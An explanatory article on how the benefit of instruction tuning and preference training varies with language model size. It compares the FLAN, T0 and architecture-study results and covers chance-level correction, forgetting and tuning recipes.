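# How the gains from instruction tuning and preference training depend on model size

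## What it means for a model to gain or lose from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions and gives answers people like. How well this works depends on the model's size. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups found that the same fine-tuning raised the test scores of large models and lowered those of small ones. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reported this for training on tasks phrased as instructions, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported it for training on human preferences. Other groups soon reported gains in smaller models too.

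Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. An 8B model has eight billion of them.

### Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

A language model estimates how probable a sequence of words is, which lets it predict the words that follow (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Large Language Models*). During pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages and other text. After "The dog runs after the", for example, it should give a high probability to the token that came next in the original text. The result is a base model, which continues text even when the text contains a request. When Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT, a 137B-parameter base model from Google, the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it produced "The dog runs after the cat".

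Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its answer. For example, a plain-English instruction to translate "The dog runs." into French is paired with the answer "Le chien court.", and training makes that answer more probable. Wei and colleagues built the instruction-tuned model FLAN by converting 62 public datasets into this form, writing ten differently worded templates for each. The tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining, so FLAN and its base model share nearly all of their training.

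Each item of preference training data consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person judged better. A sample prompt in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. An invented item for this prompt might pair a list of five usable ideas with a paragraph that wanders off into advice on writing a CV, and record that the worker chose the list. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, workers saw two responses at each stage of a conversation and picked the more helpful and honest one. Workers whose job was to provoke bad behaviour instead picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse of the pair.

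There are two common ways to train on such data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate preference model first learns to predict the human choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a preference model. Many pipelines also start with supervised tuning. Ouyang and colleagues first tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers, while Bai and colleagues skipped this stage. A score for "the RLHF model" may therefore also reflect supervised tuning.

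### Held-out tasks, zero-shot and few-shot tests

A model fine-tuned on translation will probably translate better, but it is less obvious that it will also improve at types of task absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers test this with held-out tasks, which they exclude from that data. Some earlier studies excluded only the test dataset, so a model could still train on a very similar one. Wei and colleagues instead sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and excluded whole clusters. Before testing on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference dataset and also the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. They therefore tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

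Tests also differ in whether the prompt includes solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, defined the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds some, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments. In the paper's illustration, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, the prompt contains an instruction to translate into French, the pairs "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" and "menthe poivrée", and finally the word "cheese", which the model has to translate. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so few-shot testing is not a form of training.

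The measured gain from tuning depends on how the base model is prompted. Wei and colleagues report that on SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0% zero-shot, about chance, and 92.3% with five examples in the prompt. FLAN, its instruction-tuned version, scored 92.6% zero-shot. That is a gain of 41.6 points over the zero-shot base model but only 0.3 points over the few-shot one. The base model could evidently do the task, and in the zero-shot test it mostly lacked an indication of what to do with the text. Brown and colleagues had already called zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not know what form of answer the tester wants. They also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, so the way the gain changes with size can also depend on the kind of prompt.

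For this reason, a comparison needs a base model and the tuned model made from it, tested in the same way. This is difficult because a base model may respond poorly to prompts written for the tuned one. Given FLAN's instructions, the base model LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most tasks that call for free text, so Wei and colleagues tested it with GPT-3's prompts, which resemble ordinary text to be continued. This was fairer to the base model than using identical wording, but part of any difference in scores may come from the prompts.

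### The gain and the crossover size

Write $B(N)$ for the score of the base model with $N$ parameters and $T(N)$ for the score of the tuned model made from it. The gain at size $N$ is

$$G(N) = T(N) - B(N).$$

It can be negative. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model size | Base score | Tuned score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| 8B | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| 70B | 60 | 67 | +7 |

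The crossover size is the model size at which the gain changes from negative to positive. In the invented data, it lies somewhere between 8B and 70B. Interpolation can't reliably narrow that range, because the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from −1 to +7 crosses zero at about 16B on an ordinary axis, but at about 10.5B on a logarithmic axis, which most such plots use for model size. The gain could also stay slightly negative up to 60B and then climb steeply, or cross zero more than once, and the results for these three models would be the same.

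The gain from fine-tuning can grow with model size without changing sign. If the gains from the smallest model to the largest are +2, +4 and +9, every model improves, and nobody with a small model has reason to avoid the tuning. Gains of −6, −4 and −1 also grow, but every model in the series gets worse. A study can therefore confirm that larger models benefit more and still contradict the claim that small models get worse.

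A growing gain need not mean that large models learn more from the tuning, either, because $G(N)$ also rises when $B(N)$ falls. Wei and colleagues saw the zero-shot scores of their untuned models drop with size on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, and they note that GPT-3's zero-shot scores on two reading tests fell between 13B and 175B parameters. Explaining the gain therefore requires looking at the base and tuned scores separately first.

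### Chance level

Many of the tests behind these comparisons are multiple-choice. One item in the FLAN data has a passage on Canadian citizenship, followed by the question of whether having a Canadian grandfather is enough to obtain it, with "no" and "yes" as the options. A model that guesses at random will be right half the time on questions like this. With $k$ options, the chance level is $1/k$.

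Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this with a simple model of guessing. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)/k$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}.$$

On questions with four options, a model with 30% accuracy gets about 6.7% of the answers right without guessing, and a model with 70% accuracy gets 60% right that way. The first can fall by only 5 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, while the second can fall by 45. A small model near chance has little accuracy to lose, so the absence of a large drop is poor evidence that the tuning did it no harm.

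Its measured changes are also mostly noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two models that guess independently has a standard error of about 2 points. A drop of 3 points, like that of the invented 1B model, could easily be luck. Some test sets are far smaller. One of the inference tests that Wei and colleagues used has 56 questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost 2 points. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise but does not remove the floor.

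Suppose anyway that the invented scores come from four-option questions and are exact. The share of questions the 1B model answers correctly without guessing then falls from 12% to 8%, a loss of one third. The 8B model's share falls from 26.7% to 25.3%, a loss of about one twentieth. Correcting for guessing multiplies every gain by $k/(k-1)$, here four thirds, so it doesn't move the crossover, but it does change how large a loss looks relative to the model's score before fine-tuning.

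Real models may guess unevenly, for example by ruling out one option or favouring a particular letter. They can even score below chance, as LaMDA-PT did zero-shot on a two-way sentiment test, with 41.4%. The formula then gives a negative share of known answers, which Harmon and colleagues set to zero. LaMDA-PT scored 63.3% on the same test with five examples in the prompt, so at least part of the low score came from how the model was prompted. Large models can also score close to chance. On the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test with three options, the 137B base model scored 39.6% zero-shot, which the formula converts to about 9% of answers known.

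### Three meanings of "worse"

Most studies that compare model sizes measure a loss from fine-tuning as a drop in benchmark accuracy. When training meant to make a model helpful and harmless causes the drop, researchers call the lost capability an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues call an improvement from such training an alignment bonus.

A model can also gain or lose in how much people like its answers, and this may move in the opposite direction from its benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3B preference-trained model to those of the 175B GPT-3. Yet their RLHF training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in made these losses much smaller but did not remove them all. The two measures cover different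 tasks; for example, open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the customer prompts in their preference data, while classification, which is common in benchmarks, made up only 3.5%. The comparison of the 1.3B model with GPT-3 also does not measure a gain as defined above, because the models differ in size as well as tuning. At equal size, judges preferred the tuned 175B model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

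Finally, a model can lose particular facts while its average score stays level or rises. Harmon and colleagues compare answers question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that it answers wrongly before and correctly after. A model that goes from 60 right answers out of 100 to 62 may have learned two, or it may have learned twelve and lost ten. In the 14B model of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the score rose from 69.7 for the base version to 71.3 for the instruction-tuned version, with forgetting of 8.0% and backward transfer of 8.9%. All four figures are corrected for guessing.

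Correcting for guessing matters even more here than for averages. A model that guessed blindly on four-option questions, before and after tuning, would appear to forget 18.75% of them and learn another 18.75%. A wrong answer after tuning also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised in programming seemed to forget a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, partly because they buried their answers in code, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Forgetting in this sense refers only to the change in answers. One possible cause is interference, in which learning one task overwrites what the network had learned about another, but a count of changed answers is not enough to establish it.

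## The 2021 FLAN experiment, in which small models lost and large models gained

Wei and colleagues wanted to improve zero-shot performance with FLAN, and nearly all the scores they report come from a single 137B model. Their comparison of model sizes takes up two paragraphs and a graph. Based on that comparison, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed instruction following among the abilities that appear only in large models.

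### Tuning data and training

Each training example used one of its dataset's ten templates, picked at random. Most templates stated the dataset's task directly, but up to three reversed it. For example, a reversed template might ask the model to write a film review instead of classifying one as positive or negative.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Wei and colleagues also listed the options at the end of the prompt. For example, a school science question about which season the Northern Hemisphere has when it tilts towards the Sun is followed by the options fall, winter, spring and summer. Earlier work on GPT-3 had instead compared the model's probabilities for each permitted answer. That can mislead, because a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which lowers the probability of the word "yes" itself. Listing the options makes the expected wording clear.

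Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was 0.00003. To stop large datasets from dominating, the researchers took at most 30,000 examples from each and limited how much extra weight a dataset could get for being large. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. They scored each model after the last step and averaged its scores over the templates for each dataset.

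### The comparison of five sizes

For the size test, Wei and colleagues tuned base models with 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. They held out three clusters at once: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no passage to consult). They also left out two similar clusters, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension that needs common sense. Seven clusters with about 40 datasets remained for training.

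On the held-out tasks, tuning lowered the average score of the 422M, 2B and 8B models and substantially raised that of the 68B and 137B models. The paper has a graph of these averages but no table, and its text gives only the direction of each change, so any number for the small models' losses is an estimate from the graph. The losses could not have been very large in points. Guessing on every multiple-choice question and failing every free-text one would give an average of about 34% on the fifteen datasets in these clusters, and a small model may score not far above that before tuning.

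The small models in FLAN improved on the kinds of task they were trained on and got worse only on other kinds. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, tuning helped significantly at every size on tasks that were in the tuning data. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had earlier fine-tuned models from the same pretrained family on 374 short programming problems. Compared with few-shot prompting, this raised the share of new problems solved in at least one of 80 attempts by about 10 percentage points for most model sizes from 244M to 137B parameters.

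### The capacity explanation

Wei and colleagues offered one possible explanation, based on a model's limited capacity, which grows with the number of parameters. In a small model, learning the roughly 40 training tasks fills all of this capacity, so the model does worse on new tasks. A large model still has capacity left after learning the same tasks. Training can then also teach it to follow instructions in general, and the remaining capacity lets it apply this to tasks it has not seen.

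They called this only a "potential explanation" and did not test it. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, Google's announcement of the work, also wrote only that small models "might" not have enough parameters to perform a large number of tasks. This differs slightly from the paper's explanation. It would explain why a small model gains nothing from the tuning, but not obviously why it falls below its own base model. The loss makes sense only if the new tasks displace something the model could do before.

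Neither account defines capacity or measures how much of it the tasks use. Tuning the 8B model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 tasks would test the idea directly. If the tasks crowd out other abilities, the model's performance should drop less with fewer tasks. Wei and colleagues did vary the number of training clusters from one to seven, and the average held-out score rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, with no sign of levelling off. They did not repeat this across model sizes, so it is unknown whether more tasks would have increased or reduced the small models' losses.

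The 40 tasks also seem too few to fill the capacity of an 8B model. By a rough calculation, that model has more than 30 parameters for every token of tuning data, while the 422M model has fewer than two, yet both got worse. The explanation is more plausible if pretraining had already used most of the 8B model's capacity, so that tuning overwrote some of what the model had learned. The explanation would then be about interference as much as size.

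### The untested range between 8B and 68B

Instruction tuning went from hurting performance to improving it somewhere between 8B and 68B parameters. Wei and colleagues tested no model in between, so the crossover could have been at 10B or at 60B. People often say that instruction tuning needs about 100B parameters. Wei and colleagues describe the two models that gained as "on the order of 100B parameters", and Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that the technique improves performance only at roughly 100B, though they give 68B elsewhere in that paper. 68B is the smallest tested size that gained.

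Wei, Tay and colleagues also warned that such thresholds are not fixed. They pointed to T0, an 11B model with a different architecture that had gained from similar training. Wei and colleagues cited work on BART, a 140M-parameter model that improved at new tasks after tuning on instructions accompanied by solved examples. This is hard to reconcile with a general minimum of 68B or 100B, though it does not contradict their own zero-shot result, because the BART result was few-shot.

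### Differences in pretraining and an unchanged recipe

The five base models also differed in how much text they were pretrained on. Wei and colleagues describe a pretraining corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens but do not state how much of it each model was trained on. Wei, Tay and colleagues list the amounts for the LaMDA family, to which these models belong. Their parameter counts differ slightly from those in the FLAN paper (8.6B instead of 8B, for example), but the entries appear to describe the same models. The third column below shows the 246 million tuning tokens divided by the pretraining tokens.

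| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tuning tokens relative to pretraining | Average change on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 422M | 150B | 0.16% | loss |
| 2B | 137B | 0.18% | loss |
| 8B | 132B | 0.19% | loss |
| 29B | 132B | – | not tested |
| 68B | 292B | 0.08% | gain |
| 137B | 674B | 0.04% | gain |

The models that gained were trained on two to five times as much text as the 8B model, which may partly explain their advantage. Relative to its size, though, the 8B model was trained on more text than the 137B model, at about 15 tokens per parameter compared with about 5. The most useful comparison would have been with the 29B model, which was trained on as much text as the 8B model. A gain at 29B would have ruled out the amount of text as the reason for the difference between those two models, while a loss would have left both model size and amount of text as possible explanations for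 the overall pattern.

The tuning recipe, by contrast, seems to have stayed the same across model sizes. Wei and colleagues give one learning rate and one number of steps for "all models" and mention no adjustment for size. Relative to pretraining, the 8B model therefore had about five times as much tuning as the 137B model. Austin and colleagues had used the same learning rate "for the largest model", which suggests they chose other rates for smaller ones.

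It's hard to tell which way this would bias the result. A learning rate that is too low for a small model would limit what it learns from the tuning, whereas too many steps could move it further from what it learned in pretraining. The scores also come only from the final step, so a small model that improved over the first 5,000 steps and then declined would look the same as one that got worse throughout.

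### Prompts and the tasks in the average

The base models received GPT-3's prompts and the tuned models received instructions, so part of each gain or loss may come from the difference in prompts, and that part may vary with model size. For example, a list of answer options might improve a large model's accuracy but reduce a small one's. Also testing the tuned models on GPT-3's prompts could have helped separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompts.

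The table shows the 137B model's zero-shot scores on most of the datasets in the three held-out clusters, as a rough guide to which datasets accounted for its gains. The scores come from the main experiment, which held out one cluster at a time along with any similar ones, so the gains in the size test may have been somewhat different.

| Cluster | Dataset | Base | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
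| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | +8.1 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 2 | 39.9 | 43.9 | +4.0 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | +7.7 |
| Inference | RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | +5.0 |
| Inference | WNLI | 56.3 | 61.0 | +4.7 |
| Closed-book questions | ARC, challenge set | 42.0 | 61.7 | +19.7 |
| Closed-book questions | ARC, easy set | 76.4 | 79.5 | +3.1 |
| Closed-book questions | Natural Questions | 3.2 | 18.6 | +15.4 |
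| Closed-book questions | TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.0 | +36.6 |
| Commonsense | COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 |
| Commonsense | StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 |

The largest gain is on TriviaQA, where the model has to write out the answer to a quiz question. As on SST-2, the base model did about as well as the tuned one once its prompt contained solved examples (55.1% with ten), so the tuning mostly taught it to give answers it already knew in the expected form. A small model knows fewer facts, so the same tuning would raise its score less. Wei, Tay and colleagues similarly suggest that closed-book questions may require a model with enough parameters to store the relevant knowledge. This difference in knowledge could explain part of why the gain grows with model size, whether or not large models have spare capacity for learning to follow instructions,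 but it doesn't explain the small models' losses.

Commonsense reasoning contributed much less. Wei and colleagues report that tuning helped the 137B model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets (coreference means working out which person or thing a word refers to). Nearly all of the commonsense gain came from StoryCloze, in which the model chooses the right ending to a four-sentence story. The gain of 0.6 points on COPA amounts to less than one of its 100 test questions. Many of these tasks involve continuing a text, which pretraining already teaches, so an instruction adds little.

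At 137B, tuning lowered scores on some held-out tasks. On ReCoRD, which asks for the name missing from a news passage, the tuned model scored 67.8%, while the base model scored 87.6% with one solved example in its prompt. ReCoRD was not part of the size test, but the result shows how much the effect of tuning depends on the task. An average over translation and reading comprehension, for instance, might have put the crossover at a different size. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the size test with different clusters held out would have been better than relying on a single split.

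### Tuning without instructions

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues is evidence that fine-tuning can make large models worse too. They wanted to know whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or simply from training on many tasks, so they tuned a model on the same kind of data without the instructions. A translation example, for instance, consisted only of "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." They still used instructions in the tests, because the model would otherwise have had no indication of which task to perform.

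Averaged over four held-out clusters, this model scored 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. The untuned 137B model averaged about 38.5 zero-shot on the same datasets, so tuning without instructions was slightly worse than no tuning. All three averages mix accuracies with translation scores. Tuning without instructions caused a much larger drop on closed-book questions, from about 36 to 25.5.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause here, since FLAN gained from the same kind of tasks at the same size. More probably, the model had learned to carry out tasks without reading instructions and then did badly when the tests depended on them. Something similar may have happened in the small models, even though their training data contained instructions. They could have learned to recognise each of the 40 tasks from its inputs and made little use of the instructions. They would then have answered a new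 task as if it were one of the old ones. Wei and colleagues did not compare tuning with and without instructions at the smaller sizes, which would have been one way to test this.

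## T0 and the 2022 architecture study, in which smaller models gained

In October 2021, the month after the FLAN paper appeared, Webson, Raffel and colleagues reported in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that very similar training had improved models of 3B and 11B parameters. They named the tuned model T0. The group belonged to BigScience, an open research project that studied large language models outside the big technology companies. They were surprised that FLAN's 8B model had got worse, and suggested that the type of model and the variety of the prompts might explain the difference. A second BigScience team, with some of the same researchers, soon applied the same tuning to several types of model.

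### Gains at 11B and 3B

FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, is a decoder-only model, which processes the prompt and answer as one sequence in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. T0 started from T5, a Google encoder-decoder model, in which the encoder reads the whole prompt and the decoder writes the answer using the encoder's output. T5 was also pretrained differently, with masked language modelling, in which the model fills in short stretches missing from a text. This is poor preparation for answering prompts, so Webson and colleagues used a version of T5 that had gone through another 100B tokens of ordinary language modelling. This adapted T5 is the base model in their comparison.

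The tuning data came from 39 datasets, about as many as in FLAN's size test. The researchers held out four types of task: natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The base and tuned models received the same prompts, and the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. Each score in the table is the median over all prompts for that dataset.

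| Type | Dataset | Chance | Untuned 11B | T0 11B | T0 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 44.7 | 33.7 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| Inference | CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| Inference | RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 64.1 |
| Coreference | WSC | 50.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
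| Coreference | Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 50.5 |
| Completion | COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 74.9 |
| Completion | HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 27.5 |
| Completion | StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 85.1 |
| Word sense | WiC | 50.0 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 50.4 |
| Average | | 41.7 | 43.2 | 62.5 | 51.6 |

At 11B parameters, tuning raised the score on all eleven datasets, by 19.3 points on average. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests such as logic puzzles and questions about common misconceptions, it raised the average score from 36.0 to 46.6.

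The evidence at 3B is weaker. Webson and colleagues write that training improved models "at least as small as 3B parameters", but they report untuned scores only for the 11B model. The tuned 3B model scored 8.4 points more on average than the untuned 11B model. It is very unlikely that tuning lowered the 3B model's average, because the untuned 3B model would then have to have beaten an untuned model almost four times its size by more than 8.4 points. The tuned 3B model's lead came from five datasets, though. On the other six (the three rounds of ANLI, Winogrande, HellaSwag and WiC), it was close to chance and within a point of the untuned 11B model. If the untuned 3B model was also near chance, tuning raised its average by roughly 8 to 10 points, about half of the gain at 11B. The gain would then grow with size, as in FLAN, but would still be positive at the smaller size.

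### Why the T0 comparison could hardly have shown a loss

The untuned 11B model averaged only 1.5 points above chance, so tuning could raise its score a great deal but barely lower it. If tuning had damaged an ability that the base model did not show on these prompts, the damage would not have appeared in the scores.

The prompts do seem to have failed to bring out abilities in base models. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE, an inference dataset, with the ten prompts they had used for T0. The model scored 58.8% with the prompt taken from the original GPT-3 paper, but its median score with the other nine was about 53%, close to guessing. Wei and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving their base models GPT-3's prompts, which made a loss from instruction tuning easier to detect and a gain harder to achieve.

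The adapted T5 was also a generally weak base model for zero-shot tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 6.2% right, while a GPT-3 model of about the same size got 72.5%. Part of GPT-3's lead probably came from seeing many of the test passages in pretraining. Still, part of T0's large gain must have come from the untuned model being able to do so little when prompted.

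T0's held-out tasks were also less separate from its training data than FLAN's. Webson and colleagues sorted datasets mainly by format, so the tuning data included multiple-choice questions that need common sense, such as those in Cosmos QA and Social IQa, and some closed-book questions. Wei and colleagues had excluded both kinds from their size test, along with paraphrase detection, while T0 trained on three paraphrase datasets. Webson and colleagues defend training on paraphrases by arguing that two paraphrases must each follow from the other, whereas inference only has to hold in one direction. They also cite an earlier study in which a model did worse at RTE after first training on paraphrases.

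T0's gain is still real. It picks the right ending for 95% of the stories in StoryCloze, where the untuned model did no better than chance, so it learned something useful from other kinds of task. But the comparison is better evidence that an 11B model can gain from such tuning than that the tuning does it no harm.

### Whether more varied prompts explain the difference

The 36 people who wrote prompts for BigScience had few rules, and many of their prompts are longer and more inventive than FLAN's. One prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. Webson and colleagues encouraged this variety because they wanted a model that could handle differently worded prompts.

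The T0 paper varied the number of prompts per dataset when tuning the 11B model, using one prompt, an average of 5.7, or the full set, which averages 8.03. The full set includes prompts that change the task, for example by asking for a question that fits a given answer.

| Prompts per dataset | Average on the eleven datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 43.2 |
| 1 | 57.3 |
| 5.7 | 60.0 |
| 8.03 | 62.5 |

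More prompts helped, which supports the idea that variety matters. Adding templates made almost no difference in FLAN, and Webson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own prompts were more diverse.

Yet a single prompt per dataset already produced a gain of 14 points, nearly three quarters of the total. FLAN had ten templates per dataset and its 8B model still got worse, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the loss unless decoder-only models need variety far more than T5 does. The experiment varied the number of prompts but didn't compare plain ones with inventive ones, so the style of FLAN's templates may or may not have mattered.

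The T0 experiments also bear on the idea that about 40 tasks had filled the capacity of FLAN's smaller models. T0 trained on 39 datasets and gained at 11B and almost certainly at 3B. Webson and colleagues then tuned two more 11B models, on 49 and 55 datasets. Average scores on the five inference datasets, which were held out from all three models, were 57.3 with 39 training datasets, 52.9 with 49 and 61.9 with 55. The paper's text describes an improvement at each step, but its full results table shows a drop at 49, mostly on RTE. Still, the model tuned on the most datasets scored highest, which is hard to explain if each additional task uses up scarce capacity.

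### Two very different tuning recipes

Both papers describe their method as training on many prompted tasks, but they carried it out very differently.

| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | decoder-only | encoder-decoder |
| Pretraining | next-token prediction, 132B tokens for the 8B model | masked language modelling on 1T tokens, then ordinary language modelling on 100B |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
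| Batch size | 8,192 tokens | about 1 million input tokens |
| Steps | 30,000 | 12,200 |
| Total tuning tokens | about 0.25B | about 13B |
| Model used for testing | the one after the last step | the one with the best score on validation data from the training tasks |
| Prompts for the base model | GPT-3's | the same as for the tuned model |

T0's model card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists its number of tuning steps. Multiplying that by the 1,048,576 input tokens in each batch gives about 12.8 billion tokens. When Wang, Roberts and colleagues later reproduced the procedure for their architecture study, they used 10,000 slightly larger batches, or 13.1 billion tokens. T0 was therefore tuned on roughly fifty times as many tokens as FLAN, and its learning rate was more than thirty times higher.

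The amount of tuning could explain the conflict, but this is an inference from the two recipes, and neither group tested it. The explanation is plausible because a small model may need many more examples than a large one to learn to follow instructions in general. After a short period of tuning, a small model might recognise the training tasks without having learned to use the instructions. A 137B model might get past this stage within 0.25 billion tokens. If so, FLAN's size test measured how quickly models of different sizes learn from instruction data, as well as whether they can.

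More tuning could also have the opposite effect, by causing a model to lose more of what it learned in pretraining. BigScience selected the best model on validation data, which offers some protection against this. But the validation data came from the training tasks, so the selection could not directly prevent a decline on held-out tasks.

### Six types of model under the same tuning

Webson and colleagues' other explanation was that T5's architecture and masked pretraining had prepared it better for fine-tuning. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained six models from scratch to find the best combination. They used two kinds of decoder-only model. A causal decoder, like GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT, lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. A non-causal decoder lets each prompt token draw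 on the whole prompt, as an encoder does, and limits only the answer tokens to what comes before them.

The decoder-only models had 4.8B parameters and the encoder-decoders 11B. Training them took similar amounts of compute, because each token passes through only one half of an encoder-decoder. The study pretrained every model on 168B tokens of the same web text and then tuned it on T0's data for 13B tokens. Some models were pretrained by masked language modelling and others by predicting text. When predicting text, the causal decoder predicted every next token, while the other two architectures received the start of a text and predicted the rest.

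The researchers tested the models on two collections of datasets. One consists of T0's eleven held-out datasets with T0's prompts. The other, from the research group EleutherAI, has 31 datasets with GPT-3's prompts, and random guessing scores about 33% on it.

| Architecture | Pretraining | Size | EleutherAI tests, before → after | T0 tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | predicting text | 4.8B | 44.2 → 50.4 | 42.4 → 51.4 |
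| Non-causal decoder | predicting text | 4.8B | 43.5 → 48.9 | 41.8 → 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | predicting text | 11B | 39.9 → 44.2 | 41.7 → 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | masked | 4.8B | – → 47.1 | – → 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | masked | 4.8B | – → 51.0 | – → 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | masked | 11B | – → 51.3 | – → 60.6 |

The first row is the most relevant to the conflict with FLAN. Its model is a 4.8B causal decoder trained on next-token prediction, which makes it the same type of model as LaMDA-PT and smaller than the 8B model that got worse with instruction tuning. It gained 6.2 points on one collection and 9.0 on the other. Instruction tuning therefore does not always make decoder-only models of this size worse, and architecture alone cannot explain FLAN's result.

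Differences in the amount of pretraining text are an unlikely explanation too. Wang and colleagues also tuned a version of the causal decoder pretrained on only 84B tokens, or 17.5 per parameter, which is close to the figure of about 15 for FLAN's 8B model. Tuning raised this decoder's score on the EleutherAI tests from 42.4 to 49.0.

The 4.8B causal decoder gained from tuning even though its tuning tokens amounted to about 8% of its pretraining tokens, roughly forty times the share for FLAN's 8B model. Too much tuning relative to pretraining is therefore also unlikely to explain the results of FLAN's small models.

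Masked pretraining led to better results after tuning, but only in some architectures. The encoder-decoder with masked pretraining scored highest and the one pretrained to predict text scored lowest, though both had 11B parameters. In the causal decoder, masked pretraining gave worse results than next-token prediction. So the encoder-decoder architecture was no advantage by itself. T0 seems to have benefited from combining that architecture with masked pretraining, and not from T5's longer pretraining, since the best of the six models came within two points of T0's 62.5 after training on less than a seventh as many tokens.

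Wang and colleagues did not test the masked models pretrained on 168B tokens before tuning them, because models trained to fill gaps in text do badly on ordinary prompts. After 84B tokens of pretraining, the masked encoder-decoder scored 34.6 on the EleutherAI tests before tuning, near chance, and 49.0 afterwards. The causal decoder trained on next-token prediction rose from 42.4 to the same score. The encoder-decoder gained more than twice as much only because it started lower.

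In another experiment, Wang and colleagues held the total amount of pretraining fixed. They trained the causal decoder for another 51B tokens, either still by next-token prediction or as a non-causal decoder with masked text. After tuning, the first version scored 52.1 on the T0 tests and the second 54.9. On the EleutherAI tests, the difference was only one point (51.3 and 52.3), and a version that kept next-token prediction but was tuned as a non-causal decoder also scored 52.3. Every version improved, and the pretraining objective therefore had a modest effect on how much a decoder-only model of this size gained.

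### How closely the 4.8B result matches FLAN's test

T0's tests used held-out task types, but the untuned causal decoder scored only 0.7 points above chance, so tuning could again hardly have lowered its score. GPT-3's prompts gave higher scores on these tasks than the average T0 prompt, with the largest increase for the untuned causal decoder. The 9.0-point gain from tuning would have been smaller if, as in FLAN, the base model had been given GPT-3's prompts and the tuned model had been given instructions.

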